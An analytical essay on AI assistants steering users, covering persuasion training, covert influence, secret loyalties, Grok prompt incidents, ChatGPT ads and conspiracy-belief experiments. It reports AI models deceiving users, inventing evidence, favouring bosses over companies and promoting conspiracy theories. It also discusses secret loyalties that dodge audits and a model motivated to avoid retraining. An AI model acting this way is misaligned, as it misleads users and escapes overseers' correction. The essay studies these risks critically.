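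Models trained on human feedback have learned to make wrong answers convincing, and Claude's users tended to give better ratings to conversations that had apparently misled them. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that bad feedback can affect a model beyond the conversations it comes from. They simulated users who talked to a model and rated it, then trained the model on the results. When 10% of the users rewarded answers that suited their bias, the model became less honest on a separate test, which compares what it says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a similar effect and notes that it can occur without anyone putting malicious examples into the training data.

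None of these experiments tests the full loop, in which a model influences its users and then learns from their ratings. The biased users in Hu and colleagues' simulation were biased from the start rather than made so by the model. Some of the paper's other results are uneven. In one Llama model, for example, training data with 5% bad medical advice produced less deception than data with none. A full test would follow a model through several rounds of the loop while someone independently counts its real errors.

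Counting invented evidence is also the obvious remedy. Wei and colleagues could spot the inventions, whatever the juror believed, because they had a list of the real evidence. A company can check a model's factual claims against a database, or ask reviewers who haven't talked to the model to check them. Personal advice is much harder to check because often only the user who received it knows whether it was good. A persuasive model could also mislead the company's reviewers.

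### A reason to keep its influence

If a model only has a habit of recommending Brand A, it has nothing more to gain once the user has bought a dishwasher. But if its goal is for as many people as possible to prefer Brand A, it will achieve more if people keep using and trusting it and nobody retrains it to be neutral. It therefore has a reason to protect its influence, even though nobody gave it the goal of doing so.

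This is a version of instrumental convergence, an old argument in AI safety that many different aims give a system similar reasons to gain and keep power. Aims about what people believe seem especially likely to have this effect, because beliefs change unless someone maintains them.

There is little direct evidence that persuasion training gives models such aims. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so their result isn't evidence of such aims. Chang and colleagues trained a model that argued more often against human control of AI, but it also argued more often for nearly every other position. Users fought to bring back GPT-4o, which shows that a model's influence on users can protect it, but not that the model was trying to protect itself.

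Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues that an AI system can influence people without having this kind of aim. The article defends giving AI systems some drives to benefit society, but acknowledges that such drives could lead them to seize power. Its main answer is to train in virtues, rules and simple habits instead of goals. A rule such as "proactively flag large risks" tells a system what to do when it sees a risk without giving it an outcome to bring about, so it has less reason to seek power.

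Forethought also suggests making the drives depend on context. If a system warns users about bias only when there are signs of it, its copies will have different concerns at any one time and be less likely to work together. The drives should rank below rules against deception and accepting human correction, and developers should train them less over long time spans. Developers could also put the drives in the system prompt, so that the system pursues them only because it follows instructions.

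This is a good reply to the strongest form of the argument. The article concedes that narrow drives may fail in situations nobody foresaw, but failing to give helpful advice is usually better than trying to keep power. A harder problem is that training may not produce the narrow habit the developer intended. A company that rewards an assistant for total sales over a year may give it a long-term aim, even if the company thinks of the result as a sales habit.

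### When some steering is allowed

Permitting a model to steer people can hide improper steering. Forethought gives the example of a developer that finds its model has been nudging officials toward deploying more powerful AI, though nobody told it to. If the model isn't supposed to steer people at all, this is strong evidence that something has gone wrong. If the developer has trained it to steer people toward good outcomes, the model might just believe that rapid deployment is good for humanity.

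Allowing models to steer users could make steering much weaker evidence of misalignment. As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 100 models is badly misaligned, and that such a model steers people in half of all checks. If steering is forbidden, a well-behaved model might still do it by accident in 1% of checks. A model caught steering would then have about a one in three chance of being misaligned. If well-behaved models are allowed to steer and do so in 25% of checks, the chance falls to about 2%. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, but only the first would justify stopping a product launch.

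Forethought's most important proposed remedy is to place prohibitions above any permission to steer. One of these would ban the system from influencing decisions without openly saying that it has an opinion and explaining it. Hidden influence would then still be evidence of misalignment, though Forethought admits that it would no longer prove the most serious kind. The permitted drives should also be narrow, because almost anything can pass as an attempt to promote human flourishing, whereas a developer can check whether a habit of suggesting cooperative options explains what the model did. Putting the drives in the system prompt would let investigators read them.

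Another proposal, which Forethought credits to Lukas Finnveden, is to leave these drives out of the models that AI companies use internally. Those models help build the next generation, so sabotage there would do the most damage. But companies may not want to maintain two models with different characters.

These remedies would allow an assistant to influence people openly, but would forbid almost all covert steering. The hidden arrangement with Brand A breaks the disclosure rule. Disclosure seems the right test, because a rule against undisclosed steering is much easier to enforce than one that forbids it only when the reasons are bad.

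Models can lean towards certain options even when steering is forbidden. The agent that advised analysts in Anthropic's experiment favoured the same options in most runs when nobody had told it to favour any. Developers would have to measure such leanings before they could recognise an unusual amount of steering. Forethought's argument is a thought experiment, and researchers haven't measured how often permitted steering leads investigators to excuse improper steering.

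### Why the danger may be smaller than it looks

The experiments on persuasion training used artificial audiences, and real people may be harder to fool. A simulated customer such as GPT-4o-mini can't inspect a watch case and find that it isn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could punish false claims, which would make honesty more profitable. When they showed some of the sales pitches to people, the people preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time, but they only read the pitches and didn't use the products. A simulated juror that goes from 10% to 96% certainty after three messages also seems unusually easy to exploit, and a more skeptical one might have trained the prosecutors to behave better.

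The trained models were also small, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The best commercial models are far larger and have had much more safety training, so the findings may not apply to them. The low scores of the newest models in Domingues and colleagues' study also suggest this. But more capable models aren't reliably more honest. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents ran competing businesses and emailed one another. About 13% of their 2,583 emails were misaligned, mostly because they made false factual claims, although nothing in the experiment was designed to provoke this. More capable models were no less likely to send misaligned emails. Wei and colleagues also cite a business simulation in which Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model than theirs, used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers.

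Some of the apparent lying may be hallucination, where a model states something false without recognising that it is false. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether facts that their prosecutors had invented were true. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising the inventions, especially when they were still playing the prosecutor, so at least part of the increase was hallucination. Hallucination is less sinister than lying but hardly safer, since the juror hears the same false evidence. Training the models to recognise invented facts made them almost perfect at it, yet they used misaligned tactics about as often as before, so hallucination can't have been the whole problem.

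*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) separates lying from confusion more carefully, and its results are the best evidence against the whole idea. The researchers had models act as customer-service agents whose employer would benefit from denying customers something they were owed, such as a refund. They counted a false denial as a lie only if the model had shown, by answering a neutral question before the conversation, that it knew what the customer was owed. Some of the 18 models rarely lied unless told to, while others lied without being told to in several kinds of business.

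The researchers then used these conversations for training. Rewarding a model for serving the business didn't make it lie measurably more often, and training it to be honest made it lie less. Even training that graded the model on its deception didn't make it lie more often when it had an incentive to lie, although its lies in ordinary conversations became more successful. This suggests that commercial training doesn't inevitably make a model dishonest, and that the large effects at the Old Bailey may depend on rewarding belief alone.

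The problem also has known remedies. Early stopping prevented most cases of emergent misalignment, and penalties removed most of the prosecutors' bad tactics. But a developer has to measure the bad tactics before it can penalise them. Wei and colleagues' honest prosecutors were also less persuasive than the dishonest ones, so a company that makes money from persuasion would lose sales by making its model honest.

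## Who gains power when an assistant steers its users?

An assistant's steering can be dangerous even when the assistant isn't misaligned, because one that follows its instructions perfectly gives power to whoever writes them. That is usually the company that trains the model, though an employee, a business customer, a government or an intruder may also be able to influence what it tells people. The known incidents were mostly clumsy, which is partly why people know about them. A more careful person doing the same thing to a much larger audience is a bigger worry.

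### One adviser with ten million clients

Suppose that 10 million people want advice before a referendum, and that 10,000 human advisers each talk to 1,000 of them. Every adviser is biased and makes clients 5 percentage points more likely to vote one way, but which way is as random as a coin flip. Across the country these biases nearly cancel out. The average shift has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from zero) of

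5 / √10,000 = 0.05 percentage points

or about 5,000 votes.

Now suppose that all 10 million people consult the same AI model, which has a bias of the same size. The average shift is 5 points, or 500,000 votes. Each voter gets equally biased advice in both cases, so nobody could tell from their own conversation which case they were in.

This is a little too kind to the human advisers, who read the same newspapers and may have gone to the same universities. If the correlation between any two advisers' biases is ρ, the standard deviation becomes

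5 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/10,000)

and a correlation of only 0.04 raises it from 0.05 points to 1 point. Human advisers can therefore mislead a whole country too. With a single model the correlation is 1, and one person may be able to choose the direction.

The five-point shift is an assumption. Experiments have found larger shifts right after a one-sided conversation, but they measured opinions on a scale rather than votes, and most of the effect faded within months.

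A shared model is also much easier to direct. Anyone who wanted to bias 10,000 human advisers would have to approach them all, and some would refuse or call a journalist, whereas changing a model's instructions takes one edit. If the model remembers past conversations, it could target only people who are undecided. Because the conversations are private, outsiders also have little to compare. Anyone can buy a newspaper and complain about its slant, but usually only the company can see what an assistant told a million people.

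### Who could do the steering?

| Who | Access needed | Who would be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's leadership | Authority over training and instructions | Everyone who uses the model, including through other businesses' products |
| Employee acting alone | Permission to edit the prompt or training data, or a way around the review | The same people, until a colleague notices |
| Operator | Its own system prompt | Its own customers |
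| Advertiser | Money, and a developer or operator willing to take it | Users whose conversations suit the product |
| Government | Laws, contracts, or influence over the text that models learn from | Anything from one agency's staff to a whole population |
| Intruder | Stolen access, or text planted where the assistant will read it | Anything from one conversation to every user |

A developer's leaders have the most complete access, but they may not need to give an order. In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. When Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok looked up what Musk had written. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) treats the discovery as conclusive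 evidence.

Grok's system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk's opinions. Willison's best guess was that the model inferred that they mattered because Musk owns xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation and changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. If that explanation is right, Musk's opinions could have reached Grok's users without anyone intending it.

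Other models also seem to favour whoever is in charge. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight frontier models from different laboratories made investment recommendations for a fictional company. The investments cost money at the start and paid off later. The models tended to recommend what suited the chief executive they reported to, even when this was worse for the company. The executive was a character in a prompt and didn't own the laboratory that built the model, so this is only indirect evidence that models would favour their developers' leaders. But it is a bad sign for any organisation that expects an AI adviser to be impartial about its chief executive.

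An employee acting alone can steer an assistant's users without the company's approval. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorized change to the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten the review and monitor the answers around the clock. A few months earlier, users had found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had added it without asking anyone.

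People noticed the May change within hours because Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer. Outsiders also can't check a company's claim that an employee acted alone, and that explanation suits the leadership best.

Operators can steer their customers without breaking any rules, because writing the system prompt is part of their job. Most models will follow steering instructions placed there. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier experiment in which Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 frontier models to favour a sponsored flight. Most of the models recommended it, even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative.

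#### Governments and intruders

Some governments have passed laws about what models may say. Since 2023, China has required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Governments can also exert influence through the models they choose to buy. *AI Integrity* (2026), an American policy paper, is mainly concerned with foreign sabotage, such as planting text in training data to bias a model in favour of the Chinese Communist Party. It recommends that the US government learn to test models for such biases and buy only ideologically neutral ones. It also cites a White House order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

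Testing models for hidden bias is sensible, but someone has to decide what counts as neutral. If a developer sells the same model to the government and the public, the government's definition may shape answers for everyone. The developer could make a separate version for the government, but that costs money. *AI Integrity* also points out that a biased model is hard to repair. Frontier models learn from trillions of tokens, so developers can't easily trace a bias to particular texts or remove it without making the model worse at other things.

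An intruder may not need access to the company. In August 2026, IBTimes UK reported that users had exploited a loophole involving profile bios on X to make Grok post offensive messages. These pranksters presumably wanted people to notice. Someone who wanted to steer Grok's users would instead plant text that changed its answers only slightly. The incident suggests that more than a year after the prompt scandal, people outside xAI could still influence Grok's public posts, though it doesn't show that a subtler attack would work.

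### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising is the only kind of influence over an assistant that is already a large, legal business. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for logged-in American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning that ads don't influence the answers. Ads are labeled and appear separately from the answer, and advertisers learn only totals, such as how many people clicked.

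OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. According to *Just Ask for a Table*, ads were reportedly bringing in about $100 million a year within six weeks. OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the figure had reached $1 billion by the end of August. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers so far and 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 83 countries, and 20,000 advertisers in late August.

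OpenAI still says that ads and answers are separate. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply. Another turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads, while a language model reads the chat and nominates candidates. An advertiser who pays for a place in the ad system therefore has no direct way to change the system that writes the reply.

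This is better for users than the assistant that secretly promotes Brand A. If OpenAI keeps its promise, it will not instruct its chatbot to persuade users, which was the method that influenced people most in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment.

But separate systems can still serve the same incentive. Most campaigns now use click-based or outcome-optimised bids, so OpenAI has a reason to care whether people act on the ads. It could earn more by training ChatGPT to keep people talking, or to ask about their plans in ways that reveal what they might buy. Neither would break the promise, because no advertiser would have influenced an answer. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, and for now it would have little reason to, since $1 billion a year in ad revenue is only about a dollar for each of its more than a billion weekly users.

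Advertisers don't gain much power from this arrangement, because they can't read the conversations or decide what ChatGPT says. OpenAI sees both the conversation and how the user responds to the ad, and a competitor would find it hard to collect the same information.

OpenAI's rules for ads in ChatGPT are also changing. In February, the company said that ads couldn't appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reports that by August it had begun accepting some ads for health and financial products. The February rule covers where ads appear, not what they advertise, so an ad for vitamins could still appear beside a conversation about recipes. But Southern also reports that OpenAI had changed its rules four times since March, which suggests that users shouldn't treat any of the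 details as permanent. OpenAI also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, which could mean a booking button or something closer to a sponsored participant in the conversation.

Outsiders can check whether an ad is labeled, but not whether commercial considerations influenced how OpenAI trained the model. State investigators may be able to find out more. HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that New York subpoenaed the company for records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors. OpenAI says it is cooperating.

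### Secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) points out that anyone who wanted to seize power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that enough of them could stop the attempt by refusing. If AI systems can do those people's jobs, a small group may no longer need their cooperation.

The head of an AI company, for example, might give a model a secret loyalty by training it to serve them personally while behaving normally for everyone else. Governments and businesses would then adopt the model without knowing whom it served. Developers also use their models to help build the next ones, so the model could pass its loyalty on to later models.

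A secret loyalty is more flexible than the instruction to promote Brand A or a simple backdoor, in which a particular phrase triggers a particular behaviour. A loyal model could judge when and how to help the person it served. For example, if a minister's staff used it to summarise intelligence, it might play down a warning about that person and report everything else accurately. This kind of steering might need to persuade only a few officials with an urgent decision to make, rather than millions of people.

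*AI-Enabled Coups* focuses mainly on force and control of institutions, with less on persuasion, and its argument is a forecast. Nobody has shown publicly that a developer has given a model on the market a secret loyalty. Grok's searches for Musk's posts aren't a good example, because anyone could see them.

### Why a ruler might want a divided public

Mass persuasion could also help people who already hold power. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how they would use it. In the model, a ruling elite needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change public opinion, but it doesn't know which policy it will want next year.

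Suppose that 80% of the public supports a new tax and the elite does too. If the elite later wants to scrap the tax, it will have to change the minds of 30% of the public. If support had been at 50%, it would have needed to change hardly anyone's. An evenly divided public is therefore a kind of insurance. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never gains by moving opinion further from an even split:

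|p′ − ½| ≤ |p − ½|

where p is the share of people who support the policy before the elite acts and p′ is the share afterwards.

How far the elite will go depends on the price. When it has no future to plan for, it is willing to move opinion by at most Δ, the distance at which persuasion costs as much as the policy is worth. Kunievsky's numerical examples make the cost of moving opinion by x equal to kx². If the policy is worth H, then

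Δ = √(H/k)

With H = 1 and k = 25, for example, Δ is 0.2, so the elite will pay to win a majority if it starts with at least 30% support. If AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a quarter, Δ doubles to 0.4 and 10% support is enough.

#### When rivals take turns

Competition can reverse the result. If two opposed elites take turns in power, an evenly split public is as useful to the next government as to the current one, so the current one may prefer a majority so large that its rival won't pay to overturn it. That requires support of at least ½ + Δ, which in the example is 70% before persuasion gets cheaper and 90% afterwards. Once Δ exceeds 0.5, no majority is large enough to deter the rival. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, very cheap persuasion leads both elites back toward an even split.

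The model is useful mainly because it shows that a ruler might not want everyone to agree. But it has no empirical support, and its definition of polarization is narrow. A public split evenly over a bicycle lane counts as fully polarized, even if nobody cares much. The model also applies to any elite, including a benevolent one that needs public support for a good policy.

A bigger problem is that opinion in the model stays where the elite puts it, whereas the shifts in real experiments mostly faded. An elite that shifted opinion as insurance would have to keep persuading people, which would be expensive with a traditional campaign but cheaper with an assistant that people consult every day.

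### When nobody is in charge

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI could erode people's influence over the systems that run society, step by step, until the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. Nobody would have to plan this, and it wouldn't require a sudden leap in capability or an AI hostile to people. Companies and governments have had to consider people's wishes partly because they needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and they will need people less as AI takes over that work.

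When an institution treats people badly, they can vote against it, stop buying from it or complain. If assistants influence what people want and whom they blame, those reactions become less reliable, and the bad treatment could become harder to correct. This could happen without anyone intending it. An advertiser might want customers to feel optimistic, a government might want citizens to stay calm, and users might prefer an assistant that agrees with them. Each preference might change the answers a little, and together they might leave people content with a situation they would once have rejected.

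*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like this one and points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. It is fair to question that assumption, because a severe loss of influence might provoke a backlash or cause enough disorder to interrupt the progress. But a backlash requires people to recognise what is happening, and steering might prevent that.

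The idea is also difficult to test. If people came to trust assistants more and institutions became less responsive to the public, this would fit the theory, but it would also fit many other explanations. The idea is more useful as a reason to keep measuring how much influence people have than as a prediction of when they will lose it. Still, it raises a possibility missing from a list of who might gain power, which is that users could lose power without anyone in particular gaining it.

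### Would competition or exposure prevent it?

Users can switch assistants, which gives developers a good reason to treat them well. Someone who dislikes ads in ChatGPT can pay for a plan without them or use Claude. This protects users less from covert steering, because people switch over things they notice, and most people in the experiments didn't notice that an assistant was steering them. Switching also means giving up an assistant that remembers years of conversations. Some people can't switch because their bank or employer chose the model.

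Even if rival models lean in different directions, their biases will cancel out far less than the human advisers' did, because people use so few models. Suppose the 10 million voters are divided equally among three models, each with a bias of 5 points in a random direction. The standard deviation of the average shift is 5/√3, or about 2.9 points, which is still 58 times as large as with the 10,000 advisers. In one case out of four, all three models lean the same way, so their biases don't cancel at all.

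Competition between AI companies protects users less when their models share the same biases, and the evidence suggests they often do. Most of the 23 models in the flight experiment accepted the same kind of nudge, and *Loyalty Capture* found the same deference to the boss in models from eight different developers. Developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods, so another company's model won't necessarily have different biases. Competition helps most with biases specific to one company, such as Grok's habit of consulting Musk, and much less with those that come from a commercial incentive every company shares.

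Leaks and audits have worked better, at least against hidden instructions. Users found the instruction that protected Musk and Trump by asking Grok, and xAI's promise to publish its prompts makes such instructions harder to hide. A bias that comes from training isn't written down anywhere, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that audits that look only at a model's answers can miss a narrow loyalty. Whistleblowers are a better hope for exposing that kind of bias, because training a model usually involves several people and any of them could reveal it. That protection will weaken as developers hand more of the work to AI.

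Finally, democracies have long survived media owners' influence on the public. Kunievsky cites a 2007 study by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, who compared American towns where cable companies had introduced Fox News with towns where they hadn't. They estimated that the channel had raised the Republican share of the presidential vote in 2000 by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. That is about a tenth of the shift in the referendum example, so anyone who expects an assistant to move a whole electorate by 5 points would need to explain why it would be so much more effective than a television channel. But even a small shift could decide a close election, since George W. Bush won Florida that year, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

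Fox News shows the same programme to all its viewers. Its critics can record it, and viewers who know its reputation can discount what they hear. An assistant can give each person a different answer in private, often to a question they wouldn't ask anyone else. AI also won't necessarily take influence away from existing media owners. Musk controls both X and Grok, and Google runs a search engine and YouTube as well as Gemini, so a biased assistant could add to its owner's existing influence.

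## Could it be right for an AI system to steer its users?

It seems right for an AI system to try to change its users' minds when it has good reasons and is open about doing so. Covert steering is harder to defend, even for a good cause. To justify it, its defenders need cases where people benefit from being steered but wouldn't have if they had known, and there is little evidence of such cases.

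### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known example of AI persuasion that does people good is in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only those who leaned toward believing their theory.

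Some of these people, chosen at random, then argued with the model for about eight minutes. The model had their evidence and instructions to talk them out of the theory. The others talked to it about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20% among those who argued with the model and by 1–3% among the others. In the first of the two experiments, more than a quarter of those who argued with it ended up below 50.

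People in that experiment showed no significant rebound after ten days or after two months, whereas the shifts in political opinion described earlier mostly faded. One possible reason is that the model responded to each person's own evidence. Someone who has learned why their main piece of evidence is wrong has less reason to return to their old belief.

The published numbers contained errors. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the journal *Science* alerted readers that the team had screened participants inconsistently and that the public data included stray rows. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, but still show a lasting fall in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their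 own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

The method works less well when there is little evidence to offer. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied more on urging caution and asking questions.

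None of this seems to depend on hiding the model's purpose. *Just the facts* reports an experiment in which 1,297 people talked to different versions of a debunking chatbot. The chatbot still worked when the researchers told people that it aimed to change their minds. It failed only when it had to persuade them without any counterevidence. Because participants were split among so many versions, the experiment could have missed a modest loss of persuasiveness from disclosure.

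### The same method in reverse

An AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against it. The table shows how far their belief moved on a 100-point scale.

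| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

GPT-5.2 was the exception. It usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

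In the first two experiments, people rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories as no more biased than the one that debunked them, and thought the promoter's arguments were stronger. Across all four experiments combined, the overall ratings slightly favoured the debunker, but users evidently can't rely on noticing when a chatbot is misleading them.

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate greatly reduced the effect, partly because the model then sometimes refused to promote the theory or ended up arguing against it. Some effect remained because the model could still mislead people by selecting true facts. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start, but someone who steers users covertly has no reason to arrange such a conversation.

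The debunking experiments show that AI persuasion can do good, but this result shows that whether it does depends on who chooses the conclusion. It would be safer if an assistant could avoid choosing one.

### Can an assistant be neutral?

An assistant can't avoid influencing its users, since every answer leaves something out and puts something first. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) makes this argument about a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. The director could put the healthiest food first, put the most fattening food first, or use a random order. She could also try to give customers what they would have chosen on their own, but that idea may be meaningless if their choice depends on the order.

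Sunstein and Thaler conclude that the cafeteria director should put the fruit before the desserts and let anyone who wants dessert take it. They call this libertarian paternalism, because it steers people toward what is good for them without taking away their freedom to refuse. Their other examples include employers who enrol workers in a pension plan unless they opt out, which greatly increases the number who save.

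In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that AI-powered "Choice Engines" could help people overcome poor information and biases while preserving their autonomy. But in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, Sunstein (2024) had warned that self-interested actors might use the same tools to exploit those weaknesses.

Critics writing for Cato Unbound object that calling paternalism inevitable is itself a way of framing the debate. They have a point, because the director can't avoid having some effect but doesn't have to aim for a particular one. An assistant also has options that she lacks. It can ask each user what matters to them, and it can shuffle the order of equally good products so that none gains an advantage overall. People are far more likely to agree to an operation if they hear only that 90 of 100 patients are alive after five years, so an assistant can also tell them that 10 are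 dead.

Customers in a cafeteria can also see the desserts and roughly how the director arranged them, but a user of an AI assistant sees only the answer.

### An AI that acts like a good citizen

In its article on AI as a good citizen, Forethought goes further and argues that AI systems should have "proactive prosocial drives". Besides refusing harmful requests, a system with such drives would sometimes act on its own initiative to benefit people other than its user, even if this made it slightly less helpful.

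The examples describe people at work. A delivery driver knocks to check on an elderly resident who hasn't collected their post for days. A city planner warns, without being asked, that a new housing development could flood. A financial adviser mentions that a client could leave money to charity. Forethought expects AI to take over so much work that many small acts like these could together have enormous benefits, including lower risks of war and of extreme concentrations of power.

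The people in these examples act openly. The planner, for instance, doesn't quietly make the drier site look more attractive. The examples therefore support an assistant that speaks up, but not one that steers its users covertly.

Forethought recognises that a company could pass off its own interests as prosocial, for instance by having its AI turn public opinion against regulation. It therefore proposes that an AI's prosocial drives should be uncontroversial, which would rule out trying to expand or restrict access to abortion. It also proposes that companies publish these drives, and that the AI answer honestly when people ask about them and sometimes bring them up itself.

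Forethought suggests deciding what is uncontroversial by imagining what all users would want from everyone's assistants, not only their own. Suppose two neighbours are quarrelling over a fence, and each asks an assistant for advice. If only one sues, that neighbour gains £1,000 and the other loses £3,000. If both sue, each loses £2,000. If neither sues, nobody loses anything. Each does better by suing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that assistants encourage people to settle.

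This is a good reason for assistants to suggest settling, and one of the better arguments for secrecy. An honest assistant may not prevent the fight, because a neighbour who learns that they would gain by suing can still sue. But a secretive assistant would have to hide the answer from the person who asked for it. Nobody has asked all users whether they would accept such a policy, and even someone who would vote for it in general hasn't agreed to be misled about their own fence dispute.

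#### Raising a point without pushing it

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) shows what a more open approach might look like. Its author spent only a couple of days on it and calls the conclusions very tentative.

In one example, a senator's aide asks which health bills to prioritise. The senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular in her state. The ideal assistant recommends bills that meet those criteria, then says it will "flag separately" a bill on pandemic preparedness. It admits this bill isn't a political winner, explains why it might matter enormously, and returns to the aide's question. If an assistant disagrees with a user, it should say so directly and briefly, then help anyway unless the request is harmful.

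The rule is harder to follow than it looks. In another example, a product manager who is bored at work asks about other careers, and the assistant is meant to mention doing good as one possible motive, in case it appeals. The ideal reply asks what is behind the boredom and lists "meaningful or impactful" work among several possible reasons, without saying that the assistant has any interest in that answer. The steering is very mild and the question is useful in its own right, but the case is closer to the fruit at the front of the line than to the separately flagged bill.

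Under the guidance, the assistant should also hold back when a user might find a point preachy. This is polite, but the people most likely to object will hear less about what the assistant favours than receptive people will.

### Why a good outcome may not be enough

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to Sunstein, objects to choice engines even if they work perfectly. It draws on John Stuart Mill's idea that people develop judgment by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. Someone who lets an engine choose their car may get a better one. But if they let it make every important decision for ten years, they may no longer be able to tell when to reject its advice, even though they are still free to do so.

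As evidence, the essay cites a study of high-school students who scored 48% higher on practice work when they used ChatGPT, but 17% lower on exams without it. The study shows that people can fail to learn a skill when a machine does the work. It is weaker evidence that they stop knowing what they want from life, because people have long relied on doctors and mechanics without losing their judgment about other things.

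Cosmos Institute also argues that a manipulative AI system exploits the same habit of deference that people form with a good one. The experiments on promoting conspiracy theories give this mixed support. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether toward or away from believing a conspiracy theory, but people who used AI often were harder to persuade.

People can become dependent on open advice too, so disclosure doesn't resolve the worry about users' judgment. Asking questions might resolve it, because that leaves more of the thinking to the user. Forethought's guidance often has the assistant ask what a user is trying to achieve, or whether they have missed an option.

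#### Who decides what is good for people?

A choice engine steers people toward what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased, so someone has to decide what counts as a bias. *Brave New Nudge* describes a person who eats sensibly all day and "falls apart" at ten in the evening. That might be a failure of self-control, or the person might simply enjoy dessert.

"Uncontroversial" has the same problem. One of Forethought's examples of a good citizen is an engineer who proposes building governance mechanisms into computer chips to help with AI safety, a proposal that plenty of people would oppose. Almost everyone wants to hear about a flood risk, so one reader's reply to the article, that no social drive is uncontroversial, goes too far. But people who agree on an aim often disagree about how much to give up for it, and a drive has to specify that too.

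Publishing the drives helps outsiders criticise them, but a user still can't tell when one is affecting an answer. Honest replies help only people who think to ask. Disclosure in the conversation is therefore the most useful condition, and it makes the others less important, since people can reject even a controversial view if they know they are hearing one.

Users can consent to steering in advance, without a reminder each time, if the consent is specific enough. Sunstein and Thaler describe employees who agreed in advance to save part of their future pay rises and could leave the plan whenever they liked. Similarly, the late-night eater could ask an assistant to list salads first after ten o'clock. They would know what it was doing and could tell it to stop. A line in the terms of service about promoting users' wellbeing doesn't tell them what the assistant is doing or give them a way to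 stop it.

### Four hours of sleep

Suppose a student asks an assistant for study timetables for the month before an exam, and plans to sleep four hours a night. The assistant could respond in three ways.

It could say nothing about the plan and write the timetables. This respects the request but withholds something that a decent friend would mention.

The AI system could openly object that so little sleep will probably harm the student's memory and health. It would then offer the timetables the student asked for, along with one that allows seven hours of sleep.

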